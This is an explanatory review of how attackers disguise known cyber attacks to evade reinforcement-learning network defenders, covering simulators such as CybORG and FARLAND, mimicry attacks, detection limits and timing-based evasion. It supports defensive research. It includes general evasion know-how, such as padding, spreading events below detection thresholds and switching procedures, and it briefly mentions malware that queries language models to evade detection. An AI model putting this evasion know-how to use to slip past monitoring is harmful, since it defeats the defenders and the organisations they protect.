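# Disguised Attacks on Learned Cyber Defenders: Obfuscation, Robustness and Generalisation Across Tasks

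## Learned network defenders and how they are trained

Autonomous cyber defence uses software to choose and carry out defensive actions on a computer network without a person approving each one. Typically, an intruder already controls one machine and is trying to reach others. The software can disconnect a machine, wipe and reinstall it, or divert the intruder somewhere harmless. Many organisations automate part of this work with fixed rules. Over roughly the last five years, researchers have tried to have the software learn its rules instead, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score.

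Even if a learned defender handles a known attack technique well, an attacker may be able to get past it by making the same technique look different, without inventing a new one. Security researchers call this obfuscation, or disguise. Whether it works depends on what the defender observes, what actions it can take, and what it was trained on.

### Detectors and defence policies

A detector labels activity as suspicious or not. Some detectors match network traffic against known attack patterns, and others are trained classifiers that flag malicious files. A defence policy chooses an action based on what it has observed, including the detectors' alerts. It might isolate a machine, reimage it (restore its disk from a clean copy), or move the attacker into a decoy network where the defenders can watch safely. These actions have downsides. For example, reimaging a server makes it unavailable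 to its users, even if nobody had broken in.

Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, found that researchers had concentrated on detection and largely neglected action. A policy for choosing actions does not have to be learned. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, note that scripted playbooks already isolate or reimage machines in production without human involvement. *COHORT* (2026) sorts automatic defenders into those that follow scripts, those that plan, those trained by reinforcement learning and those built on large language models.

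A sound policy can still act badly on misleading alerts. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) put simulated detectors between the attacker and the policy, so that each attacker action raised an alert only with some probability. They thought realistic probabilities were 50% for adding a user account, 15% for adding a process and 5% for opening a new session. The policy's performance changed with these probabilities, and they warn that an agent trained on the wrong ones may fail in a real network.

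### One simulated episode

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) gives a full description of CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition small enough to follow by hand. The simulated network serves a factory and has thirteen machines in three groups: ordinary workstations, supporting servers, and an operational group with one critical server. The attacker starts with complete control ("root access") of one workstation, which the defender can never win back, and tries to reach and disrupt the critical server.

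The *state* is everything true of the network at a given moment, including which machines the attacker controls. The *observation* is the part of it that reaches the defender. At each step the defender chooses one *action* out of 145 and receives a *reward*, here always zero or negative:

R = −0.1 (H − 1) − V − B − 10 D

H is the number of hosts and V the number of servers that the attacker fully controls. B is 1 if the defender has just used the penalised Restore action, and D is 1 if the attacker has just disrupted the critical server. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions.

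Suppose the attacker takes two steps to list nearby machines and find out what one of them runs. The defender uses Monitor, which scans the whole network, on both steps and receives a reward of 0 each time. On the third step, the attacker exploits a flaw and gains limited access to a second workstation. If the defender responds immediately with Remove, the attacker loses that access and the defender receives no penalty. If the defender waits a step, the attacker gets root access, Remove stops working, and every further step brings a penalty of 0.1. Only Restore can then clear the machine, and using it carries a penalty of 1.

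The value of Restore depends on how many steps remain in the episode. Restore carries a penalty of 1, and leaving the compromise in place carries a penalty of 0.1 per step, so with more than ten steps left, Restore lowers the total penalty even if the attacker would have gone no further. Usually the attacker would have gone further, and a single disruption of the critical server carries the same penalty as ten Restores.

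A learned defender develops its policy by playing many episodes, rather than following hand-written reasoning. After each batch of episodes, a training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to a higher *return*, the sum of rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which produces an action even in situations it has never met. One comparison by Oesch and colleagues ran for 100 million training steps. Training nearly always happens in a simulator because a defender would make too many mistakes to learn on a working network.

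### What the defender cannot see

A defender in a real network never sees the true state of the network. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) built a test network of eight virtual machines. Every five seconds, their defender receives only the following for each machine: a count of new alerts, whether the machine is up, whether a decoy service is running there, whether any trap has gone off, and the times of recorded exploit attempts and decoy contacts. It is not told whether the attacker controls the machine or what the attacker just did. Simulated users make attacks harder to distinguish from normal activity, because an administrator's routine health check produces the same kind of scan as an intruder's reconnaissance, and a backup job opens a remote session that overlaps with the intruder's in the log.

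The usual formal description is a *partially observable Markov game*, which Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, define for cyber defence along with several simpler models. It consists of:

- a set of players, here the defender (blue), the attacker (red) and, where the simulator models them as agents, ordinary users (gray or green);
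- a set of states S, and a set of actions Aᵢ for each player i;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s becomes s′ when the players jointly take the actions a;
- a reward function Rᵢ for each player;
- a set of possible observations Ω, and for each player a function Oᵢ(o | s, a), the probability that the player receives observation o.

The defender looks for a policy that maximises its expected return, which depends on both its own policy and the attacker's. If the attacker follows a fixed rule, one can include that rule in P, and the game becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process*, which has a single decision-maker. Most training solves this simpler problem, which gives a good policy against that attacker but no guarantee against any other.

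The same observation can fit many states, so a defender has to use its history. *SoK*, a review of deep reinforcement learning in security (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), gives the two standard ways to do this. The defender can keep a running probability for each hidden state (a *belief*) or use a neural network with memory. Disguising an attack changes the observation function, so the attacker's action has the same harmful effect on the state but the defender receives different evidence of it.

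### Tactics, techniques and procedures

Security analysts describe an attacker's behaviour at three levels, called tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). A *tactic* is an aim, such as finding out what is on the network. A *technique* is a general method of achieving that aim, such as listing the other machines. A *procedure* is a particular way of carrying out the technique. For example, one intruder on an office computer might read its record of recently contacted machines, while another might try every address in turn. Both use the same technique for the same purpose, but the second generates far more traffic.

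ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. It also lists the kinds of data in which each technique may show up. Oesch and colleagues used the techniques to define the simulated attacker's actions, and the data sources to decide which detectors might detect them.

Simulators tend to model attacks only at the level of the technique. In CAGE Challenge 2, the attacker has a single action for finding out what a machine runs. CAGE Challenge 4 has an aggressive and a stealthy version of this step, which is better but still far less varied than real procedures. A defender trained this way probably gets little practice at recognising the same technique in different forms.

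### The simulators and their attackers

Much of the evidence on learned defenders comes from CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, which researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group introduced. It can run a scenario as a fast simulation or as an emulation, with real software on virtual machines. In the original test, described in *CybORG*, Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) trained 21 attacking agents in simulation on a network of three machines. They then ran each agent ten times in emulation, where 139 of the 210 runs (66%) succeeded. This is weak evidence about defence, although Du and Kiekintveld cite the figure as a warning about defenders. One of the failures is still useful to know about, because the agent had apparently come to rely on a quirk of the simulator's observations that the emulator did not reproduce.

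The CAGE challenges run on CybORG. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) traces them to a defence research partnership of the UK, the USA, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The first two challenges used a small company network, and the third used a network of drones. In the fourth, five defenders each guarded part of a larger network.

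FARLAND comes from MITRE and the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to the acknowledgements of *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021). Its designers wanted to vary the defence problem so that an agent could train on increasingly difficult scenarios. They included attackers that tamper with what the defender observes as well as attackers that only break in. Standen and colleagues describe FARLAND as focused on network traffic, whereas CybORG deals with events on individual machines. In *Toward World Models for Network Defense*, Molina-Markham, Potteiger and colleagues use language models to generate more realistic user behaviour for FARLAND's next version.

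Yawning Titan, supported by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is the most abstract of the group. It reduces the network to a graph of connected nodes and the attacker to a set of probabilities, so experiments run quickly, but researchers can learn little from them about any particular real attack.

These simulators can give the defender a lot of information about the attack. The standard CAGE Challenge 2 observation has two entries per machine: whether the attacker scanned or exploited it on the last turn, and how far the attacker has compromised it. Kiely and colleagues call the challenge partially observable, but Oesch and colleagues report that by default the defender always observes the attacker's actions. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a guide that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) complain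 of "magic" observations, which are facts read straight from the simulator that no real monitoring tool could supply. Disguising an attack has little effect when the simulator reports the attack directly to the defender.

The attackers are mostly scripted. CAGE Challenge 2 has three: B-line, which knows the network layout and heads straight for the critical server; Meander, which takes over each group of machines before moving on; and Sleep, which does nothing. Several entrants trained a specialist policy against each attacker and added a selector to identify which one was present. Kiely and colleagues judged this the most capable approach, although the selector had only two active attackers to tell apart.

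The scripted attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 chooses its actions at random, using a fixed table of probabilities that depend on how much access it has to its current target. Rice and colleagues altered six of the table's eight rows and made the attacker return more often to machines it already controlled. The average score of KEEP, one of the two reference defenders, fell from −187 to −1,116, and that of the other, H-MARL Expert, fell from −136 to −843. The altered attacker spends more of its time on damaging actions, so some of the drop would have occurred however well the defenders coped. The scores also need careful interpretation because about 41% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker comes from a penalty for Restore actions that is missing from the challenge's published reward tables.

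A learned attacker has its own policy and reward, and can train against the defender it will face. It may then find weaknesses that nobody writing a scripted attacker thought of. Training both sides together is less stable, because each is learning against an opponent that keeps changing. Hicks and colleagues recommend such joint training where feasible, and say that most environments still pit the defender against one or more attackers with fixed strategies.

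### How close they are to real networks

Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use in 2023. In November 2026 Rice and colleagues still knew of no defender in production whose response policy was trained with reinforcement learning.

The most realistic recent trial is that of Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained defenders in simulation and then set them to protect an emulated network of 37 virtual machines for two hours at a time against an automated attacker. A "guided" version of the attacker kept to the fastest route to its target, while an "exploratory" version roamed. Average returns with simulated users active were as follows (closer to zero is better):

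| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No action at all | −10,875 | −2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | −12,157 | −9,525 |
| Learned policy | −14,270 | −13,205 |
| Learned policy, trained with alert errors | −8,597 | −5,812 |
| Human operators | −2,875 | −2,956 |

Only the policy trained with false and missing alerts beat the hand-written rule. The other learned policy did worse than the rule against both attackers, and against the guided attacker every automated defender did worse than doing nothing. False alerts were the main problem, because the defenders kept shutting down healthy machines. Only five human operators took part, so their lead is a rough indication. Nyberg and colleagues call their approach "still far from being practical to a real organization".

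Defenders can also be trained without a simulator. Du and Kiekintveld trained theirs directly on the eight-machine test network for three days, and its losses were roughly half those of two standard learning methods. The experiment included only two scripted attackers and no real users.

There are also reasons to discount some of the better results. McFadden and colleagues examined 66 papers for eleven methodological faults and found an average of 5.8 per paper, with at least two in every paper. Only seven of the papers were about autonomous cyber defence, so the average describes security applications in general more than this field.

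A high score in a simulator usually means that a defender copes with a few scripted attackers whose actions always leave much the same traces. A real attacker can choose which traces to leave, so such a score does not show whether the defender would still recognise an attack it has mastered if the attack's appearance changed.

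## What it means to disguise a known attack

An attacker disguises a known attack by carrying it out in a way that keeps its harmful effect but changes what the defender is likely to observe. An intruder who leaves a database alone to avoid detection has not disguised a theft, and neither has one who steals it by an unusual route that leaves the usual traces.

To put this more exactly, let P₀ be the probability distribution over what the defender observes (alerts, log entries, traffic counts) when only ordinary users are active. Let P₁ be the distribution during an attack that the defender already handles. Another way of carrying out that attack, with distribution P₂, is a disguise if

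1. it causes the same harm about as reliably, and
2. P₂ differs from P₁.

The attacker changes the evidence by choosing different actions, but has no control over the observation function, which depends on the network and its sensors.

The attacker usually wants P₂ to be close to P₀, so that the attack passes for ordinary use. The definition does not require this, because a learned policy can also fail on an attack that resembles nothing in its training. Whether an attack is disguised therefore depends on the defender, since a defender can fail to recognise an intrusion that is familiar to another trained on a different version of it.

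### Mimicry attacks

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, developed this idea for detectors that learn how a program normally behaves and raise an alarm when it behaves differently. They chose pH, a detector that monitors the requests a program makes to the operating system. In essence, pH records every run of six consecutive requests during training, then counts later runs that did not occur in training. Attacks tend to stand out because they make a program issue requests in an order it normally wouldn't.

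They trained pH for two days on a file server handling hundreds of large downloads, and confirmed that it detected a published attack on that server. Then they wrote a program to search for a disguised version of the attack. This version had to keep the attack's requests in order, padded with harmless ones, so that every run of six consecutive requests was one pH had already recorded. The first search found nothing, because no chain of familiar runs led to three of the requests the attack relied on, so they rewrote the attack to do without those three. The new version no longer gave the intruder an interactive session, but it still created a hidden administrator account. This time the search found a sequence of about 135 requests, eight of which belonged to the attack, with no unfamiliar runs.

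Wagner and Soto acknowledge that they never ran the disguised attack against a protected machine and only checked the sequence with a stricter detector related to pH. They tested one attack on one program with one detector, and assumed that the attacker knew how the detector worked and roughly what it had learned. Their result shows that such attacks can exist, but not how often an attacker could find one. The detector is long out of date, but one part of the argument still applies. An attacker can do anything that a detector trained on normal behaviour would accept as normal, and a loose record of normal behaviour gives the attacker many options.

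### The attack still has to work

Much of the research on fooling classifiers concerns images, where an attacker can change each pixel slightly and still have a valid picture. Even a small change to a program can break it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes what changes when the disguised object has to keep working.

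Suppose a classifier reduces a program z to a list of numerical features, x = φ(z). The usual approach is to look for a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ as harmless, often with a cap on the size of δ. But nobody can run a list of features. The attacker has to change the program itself, by some transformation T, and what comes out is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for side effects: features that change only because the altered program must still be valid. For example, adding a call to some function may require adding everything that function depends on. The attacker generally can't work out η in advance, and it may make the program look either more or less suspicious.

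Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on T. The attacker can make only certain changes. The program must keep its behaviour, which they define as passing a set of tests because no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. The program must also look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the changes must survive routine cleaning, such as removing unused code. They prove that a working disguise exists only if some permitted change to the features would fool the classifier. The converse can fail because of η, but it holds if the attacker can set every feature at will, as with the pixels of an image.

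One study used 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, and transplanted pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. It only added code, to avoid breaking the malware. Each disguised app took a few minutes to produce on average, and the apps evaded both a leading classifier of the time and a version hardened against evasion. The test favoured the attacker, who knew everything about the classifier.

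A network intrusion fits the same scheme if z is the attack as carried out and φ is the defender's sensors. But an intrusion takes time and the defender can intervene partway, so the disguise has to work while the defender is acting. Disguise also differs from the small input perturbations familiar from image recognition, because a disguised intrusion may produce very different observations from the original. The attacker is limited mainly by the need to keep the attack working, and much less by the size of δ.

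### What disguise is not

A disguised attack keeps a technique the defender has met but changes the procedure or the activity around it, whereas a new technique reaches the attacker's aim by a general method the defender has not met. The boundary depends on how finely one divides techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April 2026 version of ATT&CK has 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for company networks, and two analysts could reasonably classify the same intrusion differently. For a learned defender, the more useful distinction is whether it has already learned a response that would work. With a disguised attack it often has, and the difficulty is recognising when to use it.

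*Network Defense is Not a Game* distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts what the defender learns from. Disguising an attack is a form of evasion, since it changes what the defender encounters after training rather than the training itself.

Random behaviour alone does not disguise an attacker. The scripted attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 leaves different traces in every episode, but they all come from the same distribution, which the defender trains on. Rice and colleagues built an altered attacker that follows a different distribution, but it also does more damage, so it does not test disguise alone.

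Finally, an intruder can switch off the monitoring instead of hiding from it. ATT&CK used to put both under a single tactic, Defense Evasion, which MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026. MITRE describes Stealth as "blending in with legitimate activity or minimizing observable signals" while leaving the defences intact. Stealth is close to disguise as defined here, but it also covers methods that were stealthy from the start rather than changed to become so.

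### Four ways to change the evidence

The simplest disguise changes an attack's form but not its behaviour, as when a malware author encrypts a file that detectors already recognise. A detector that matches the file's exact contents then misses it, even though the program's network connections look the same as before. Nadeem, Verwer and Yang (2023) warn in *Learning About the Adversary* that malware detectors can fail if they rely on appearance, and that features describing behaviour are more robust. They also cite an experiment in which changing less than 1% of a program's code fooled several leading classifiers.

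An attacker can change the *timing* by spreading the same events over a longer period, which lowers their rate, or by moving them to hours when similar activity is common. ATT&CK lists delay among its Stealth techniques.

An attacker can also *mix in ordinary-looking activity*. All the original evidence remains, but it makes up a smaller share of what the defender observes and no longer arrives in an unbroken sequence. Wagner and Soto's attack did this with padding, and the deceptive attacker in *Network Defense is Not a Game* did it by adding actions typical of ordinary users to a known data theft.

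Using *a different procedure* for the same technique usually produces the largest change. For example, an intruder who reads a machine's record of recent contacts instead of trying every address may leave evidence only in a different log, or in none. Nadeem and colleagues describe an attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) as extremely difficult to alter because they reflect the attacker's training. That is more convincing for tactics and techniques than for procedures, since an intruder who knows two ways to list machines can easily switch between them.

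### The most that any detector can catch

If a disguised attack produces nearly the same observations as ordinary use, no detector can reliably tell them apart, however well its designers built it. The *total variation distance* between two distributions makes this precise. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

TV(P₀, P₂) = max over all sets A of |P₂(A) − P₀(A)|

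It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Now take any detector, and let A be the set of observations that set off its alarm. Its false-positive rate is P₀(A), and its true-positive rate is P₂(A). Since A is one of the sets in the maximum,

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₂)

If the distance is 0.2 and the detector raises false alarms 1% of the time, it catches at most 21% of attacks. Even a detector that reaches this limit may be of little use, because if one period in a thousand contains an attack, it raises nearly 50 false alarms for every attack it catches.

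The same argument applies to a defence policy that isolates a machine instead of raising an alarm. The probability of isolating the machine during an attack can exceed the probability of isolating it during ordinary use by at most the same distance. Training cannot change this limit, because it depends only on the observations.

Better observations, such as a longer record or an additional log, can increase the distance but never reduce it. If the distance is 0.2 in each of ten independent periods, it can reach 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, over all ten together. The limit also does not prevent a defender from detecting a disguise that looks unlike both the known attack and ordinary use. A defender that misses such a disguise has not learned to use the available evidence, and better training could fix that. In a real network nobody knows P₀ or P₂ exactly, so the inequality is more useful for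 reasoning about what is possible than for predicting a detection rate.

### A timing example

Suppose a network produces an average of 100 events an hour, arriving independently at a steady rate. The hourly count then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here 10. An intruder who needs 60 extra events and produces them all in one hour raises the count by 60/10 = 6 standard deviations. Over 25 hours, the background averages 2,500 events with a standard deviation of 50, so the same 60 events raise the total by only 60/50 = 1.2 standard deviations.

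If the defender sets the alarm threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, it catches the one-hour version almost every time and the 25-hour version about 13% of the time. The total variation distance in the 25-hour case is about 0.45, so the general limit on the detection rate is about 46%. This limit is often loose when the false-alarm rate is low.

Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2016) proved the rule behind the example in *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels*. In their setting, a sender hides a message by adding packets to a stream, and an observer sees only when packets pass. If the background averages N packets over some period, the sender can hide a number of extra packets proportional to √N. If the number grows faster than that, an observer can detect them with high probability by counting packets. They also showed that when the extra packets arrive at random in the same way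 as the background, the total count contains all the information useful for detection. If the intruder's 60 events arrive that way, analysing the timings would not improve on 13%.

Real traffic departs from this model in ways that can help either side. It often comes in bursts, so counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows and the attacker's extra events are harder to detect. But a defender can often see which account or machine produced each event, and sixty events from an account that normally produces two a day are easy to notice, whatever the rest of the network is doing. The defender's memory also matters, because a defender that considers only the latest hour sees an average of 2.4 extra events, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and has little chance of noticing them.

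### What disguise costs the attacker

The time an attacker needs to hide extra events by slowing down grows with the square of their number. To keep n extra events within k standard deviations of a background rate λ, the attacker needs a time of n²/(k²λ). Doubling the 60 events to 120 therefore lengthens the 25 hours to 100. During that time, someone may reinstall the machine, change a password or find the intrusion by accident. A detector that forces an intruder to slow down is therefore useful to a defender even if it never raises an alarm.

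Disguising an attack can also limit what the attacker can do. Wagner and Soto could hide their attack only by giving up the interactive session, and with it the intruder's freedom to decide what to do next. They also considered a more passive attacker, who waits for a moment when the original attack would look normal, but noted that such a moment may never come. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided ordinary code obfuscation in their Android experiment because the disguise itself might make the apps more suspicious.

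Some effects of an attack cannot be hidden. If an attacker stops a critical server, the people who depend on it will notice, however quietly the attacker reached it. On a smaller scale, Wagner and Soto note that a hijacked program may start to behave abnormally after it has made the harmful requests, so the detector raises an alarm, but late. Disguise is probably most useful to an attacker who wants to stay in a network or copy data from it, and less useful to one who wants to cause visible damage, although it can still hide the steps leading up to the damage.

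### Attackers who use only administrative tools

Many intruders bring little or no software of their own and rely on the tools that administrators use, which security analysts call living off the land. In *Ambiguous Techniques*, Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025) call a technique ambiguous when its observable traces are not enough to determine whether the person using it means harm. Looking up a machine's network settings is an example.

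Whether such an intruder is disguised depends on which attacks the defender trained against. If the defender trained against an intruder with custom malware, and the intruder then switches to built-in tools to do the same damage, the attack is disguised by a different procedure. If the defender trained against built-in tools, P₂ is the same as P₁ and nothing is disguised, though the attack may still be very hard to detect because P₁ was already close to P₀. Training on more varied attacks might help in the first case, but in the second the defender needs better evidence.

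Feffer and colleagues suggest looking for that evidence in context: who used the tool, with what privileges, at what hour, on which machine, and what else happened around the same time. Several kinds of information-gathering may each look harmless but form a pattern when they involve the same user or machine. They advise against requiring a strict order of events in most cases, since the complexity and overhead often outweigh the benefit. Attackers could also defeat a strict order more easily, by padding or rearranging the steps. In terms of the inequality, context enlarges the observation, which can increase the distance between attack and ordinary use.

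In a follow-up, *Context to Confidence*, Cunningham and Feffer (2026) score log sources on six measures. These include robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to evade detection, and coverage, which is how many ways of carrying out a technique the source can reveal. Analysts first assigned the scores by hand, and an AI model then extended them to more cases. The scores are a reasonable guide to which logs to collect, but they are expert judgements, not measured evasion rates.

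### Disguise in real intrusions

Industry data on real intrusions gives only indirect evidence about disguise. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), a research group within MITRE, calls living off the land common but gives no figure. In its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike classes 82% of its 2025 detections as "malware-free". That fits with widespread use of legitimate tools and stolen passwords, but it doesn't show how many of these intruders had changed a known technique to avoid notice, and it leaves out every intrusion that CrowdStrike missed.

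How long intruders go unnoticed is a little more informative. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median time before discovery rose from 11 days to 14, which Kutscher thinks likely reflects attackers' greater skill, particularly at evading defences. For espionage the median was 122 days. Some spies went unnoticed for so long by staying on routers and similar devices, which usually lack the monitoring software found on workstations. One family of malware on such devices lasted nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90.

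Many criminals instead hurry, counting on finishing before anyone responds. CrowdStrike found that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to a second, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. In the timing example, with a background of 100 events an hour, an intruder who stays within 1.2 standard deviations can add about eight events in 29 minutes and about 650 in 122 days. Defenders therefore face some attackers who have time for every kind of disguise, and others who can still change an attack's form or procedure but can hardly hide it by spreading it out.

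Some attackers use language models for disguise. Kutscher names two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query a language model while running to evade detection. He doesn't report how often this happened or how well it worked, and he attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and systemic failures. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" than the year before, but that figure covers any use of AI, not just disguise. Both sources cover 2025, and language models have become much more capable since then.

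## How disguised attacks defeat learned defence policies

A disguised attack can get past a learned defender in two ways. The detectors may miss the activity, so the policy receives observations that look like ordinary use. Or the policy may receive adequate evidence and still act wrongly, because it learned to rely on a feature that happened to accompany the attacker in training.

In the notation used above, a policy π isolates a machine during a disguised attack with probability

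Σₒ P₂(o) π(isolate | o)

where the sum runs over every possible observation o. If this is low for every policy with a tolerable rate of false alarms, the observations are at fault and the defender needs better sensors. If it is low for the policy that training happened to produce, but would be high for another, the policy is at fault. One way to tell these apart is to retrain the defender against the disguised attack with the same sensors. If it recovers, the evidence was there all along. If it doesn't, either the evidence is too weak or the training failed, and it can be hard to say which.

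### Relying on incidental features

Suppose that, during training, a burst of scanning occurs in 99% of attacks and 1% of ordinary periods, while an unexpected remote session occurs in 90% of attacks and 5% of ordinary periods. The attacker needs the session but could do without the scanning. Scanning is the better predictor, so training favours a policy that acts on it. If the attacker then switches to a quieter way of finding machines, and scanning becomes as rare during attacks as at other times, a policy that relies only on scanning catches 1% of attacks. A policy that relied on the session would still catch 90%. The total variation distance between attack and ordinary use is still at least 0.85, so the first policy fails because it relies on scanning, not because the disguised attack is too similar to ordinary use to detect.

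Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, and have studied it mostly in detectors. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites experiments in which detectors trained on standard traffic datasets learned port numbers (which identify the service a connection is for) and address ranges, instead of how attack traffic behaves. Such shortcuts are hard to remove. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026), researchers replaced exact port numbers with broad ranges, but detectors trained on one industrial network still failed on two others, even though nobody was trying to evade them. The port range that one detector relied on most was 96 and 435 times as common in its training attacks as in attacks on the two other networks.

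Defence policies can also learn to depend on features of a simulator that real networks lack, such as a fixed order of turns. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE, a reimplementation of CAGE Challenge 2 in which the defender normally moves before the attacker at each step. A defender trained in that order scored −17.2 on average, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. One trained with the attacker moving first fell only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the order was reversed.

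In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) found a comparable weakness in six defenders they had entered in CAGE Challenge 2. They swapped the names and operating systems of two servers, leaving the attackers and the shape of the network unchanged. The losses of their two best defenders roughly tripled, while a simple rule that only used Restore scored within a few percentage points of its earlier result. Each machine has a fixed place in the observation, so the defenders had learned what to do about specific machines. They had probably learned which decoy to put on each server, and decoys only work with the right operating system.

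### The FARLAND experiment

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) tested a form of disguise in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, which introduced FARLAND. The attacker aimed to steal sensitive data from one of the network's ten machines, and planned its moves using known tactics, techniques and procedures from the ATT&CK catalogue.

The defender observed counts of file transfers, web requests, messages, remote logins, and quiet or aggressive scans on each machine. It also received counts of failed requests and file searches. At each step it could isolate a machine or move it to a new or existing decoy network. The reward favoured trapping the attacker over isolating it, and penalised interference with machines that were behaving normally. An episode ended when the attacker stole the real data or a fake copy, or after 100 steps.

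The defenders were trained with three learning algorithms at several learning rates, for about 5 million steps or 120,000 episodes. In the best runs, the average reward approached 1 because the defender had learned to let the attacker steal the fake data. In some other runs, the defender settled on a poor policy and the attacker usually got away with the theft.

Molina-Markham and colleagues then had the attacker commit the same kind of theft while adding actions that resembled ordinary use. They trained a defender against it using one of the algorithms that had worked before, with the same configuration. The defender never learned a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real data in most episodes. The researchers call the defender's performance "significantly degraded" but give no percentage.

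The plots show a defender learning against the disguised attacker, and they carry the label "poisoned". The experiment therefore doesn't show how a finished policy would respond to a disguise it had never met, though the paper's text partly suggests that it does. In one respect the result is worse for the defender than being fooled by an unfamiliar disguise, since even practice against the disguise didn't help. The counts may have been too crude to separate theft from ordinary use, or training may have failed to find a policy that would have worked. The second explanation is quite plausible, because some training runs had failed even without a disguise.

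Molina-Markham and colleagues also describe a more capable attacker, which would work out what observations would most mislead the defender and which actions would probably produce them. *The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024) reports that FARLAND did not implement this attacker and that other researchers cannot examine FARLAND's code because it is closed. Molina-Markham and other colleagues later used FARLAND to train defenders on many tasks, in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025).

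### A scripted attacker with one rule changed

Even a small change in an attacker's behaviour can make a trained defender perform worse. Wolk and colleagues altered Meander, a scripted attacker that takes over each group of machines before moving on. Meander does not attack a machine it has already exploited, even if the defender has since cleared it. The new version, RandomMeander, can attack any known machine, which makes it slower because it wastes turns on machines it already controls.

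They ran each defender for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps against both attackers. None of the six learned defenders had trained against RandomMeander.

| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action at all | −972.4 | −794.0 | +18.3% |
| Random actions | −566.4 | −428.2 | +24.4% |
| Rule that only restores | −192.6 | −175.2 | +9.0% |
| Vote among five groups of policies | −19.5 | −26.8 | −37.9% |
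| Vote among seven policies | −19.8 | −26.3 | −33.0% |
| Policy trained on attackers in sequence | −18.2 | −24.7 | −35.3% |
| Similar policy, with a learned encoding of actions | −24.3 | −27.0 | −10.9% |
| Single tuned policy | −22.8 | −37.5 | −64.5% |
| Separate policies for action and target | −57.9 | −42.1 | +27.3% |

All the defenders without learned policies did better against the slower attacker, but five of the six learned defenders did worse. Wolk and colleagues think this is partly because the learned defenders had never faced an attacker that returned to a machine it had lost. The percentages exaggerate the drop, since three of the five lost about seven points, one lost fewer than three, and all five stayed far ahead of the simple rule. The sixth learned defender, which improved, had been by far the weakest of them against Meander, and may have been less closely fitted to Meander's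 behaviour.

RandomMeander isn't a deliberate disguise, because its designers relaxed a rule for choosing targets without trying to make the attack look different. It also caused 18% less damage when unopposed, so it fails the condition that a disguised attack should do the same harm about as reliably.

The test leaves some doubt about how much of the loss was due to weaknesses in the defenders. Clearing a machine usually removes Meander from it for good, but not RandomMeander, so even a well-trained defender might lose more points to RandomMeander than to Meander. Settling this would require training a defender against RandomMeander and measuring how well it could do.

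McFadden and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2026, using the two standard attackers in MiniCAGE. Against B-line, which heads straight for the critical server, defenders trained on B-line scored −19.0 and those trained only on Meander scored −79.0. Against Meander, defenders trained on Meander scored −61.0 and those trained only on B-line scored −104.1. The 95% confidence intervals are well apart in both cases. Since better policies were possible with the same observations, the lower-scoring defenders did worse because they had trained on the wrong attacker.

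### Adversarial policies

An attacker who can practise against a particular defender can learn which actions cause that defender to make mistakes. An opponent trained this way against a fixed policy is called an *adversarial policy*. Like an attacker using disguise, it can influence what the other side observes only through its own actions.

A fixed defender becomes part of the attacker's environment, just as a fixed attacker becomes part of the defender's. If the defender follows a policy π, and the attacker takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

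P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where b is the defender's action. (For simplicity, the formula treats the defender as observing the state.) The attacker can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the defender's weaknesses. It doesn't need to know how the defender works inside, but it does need to play against it many times.

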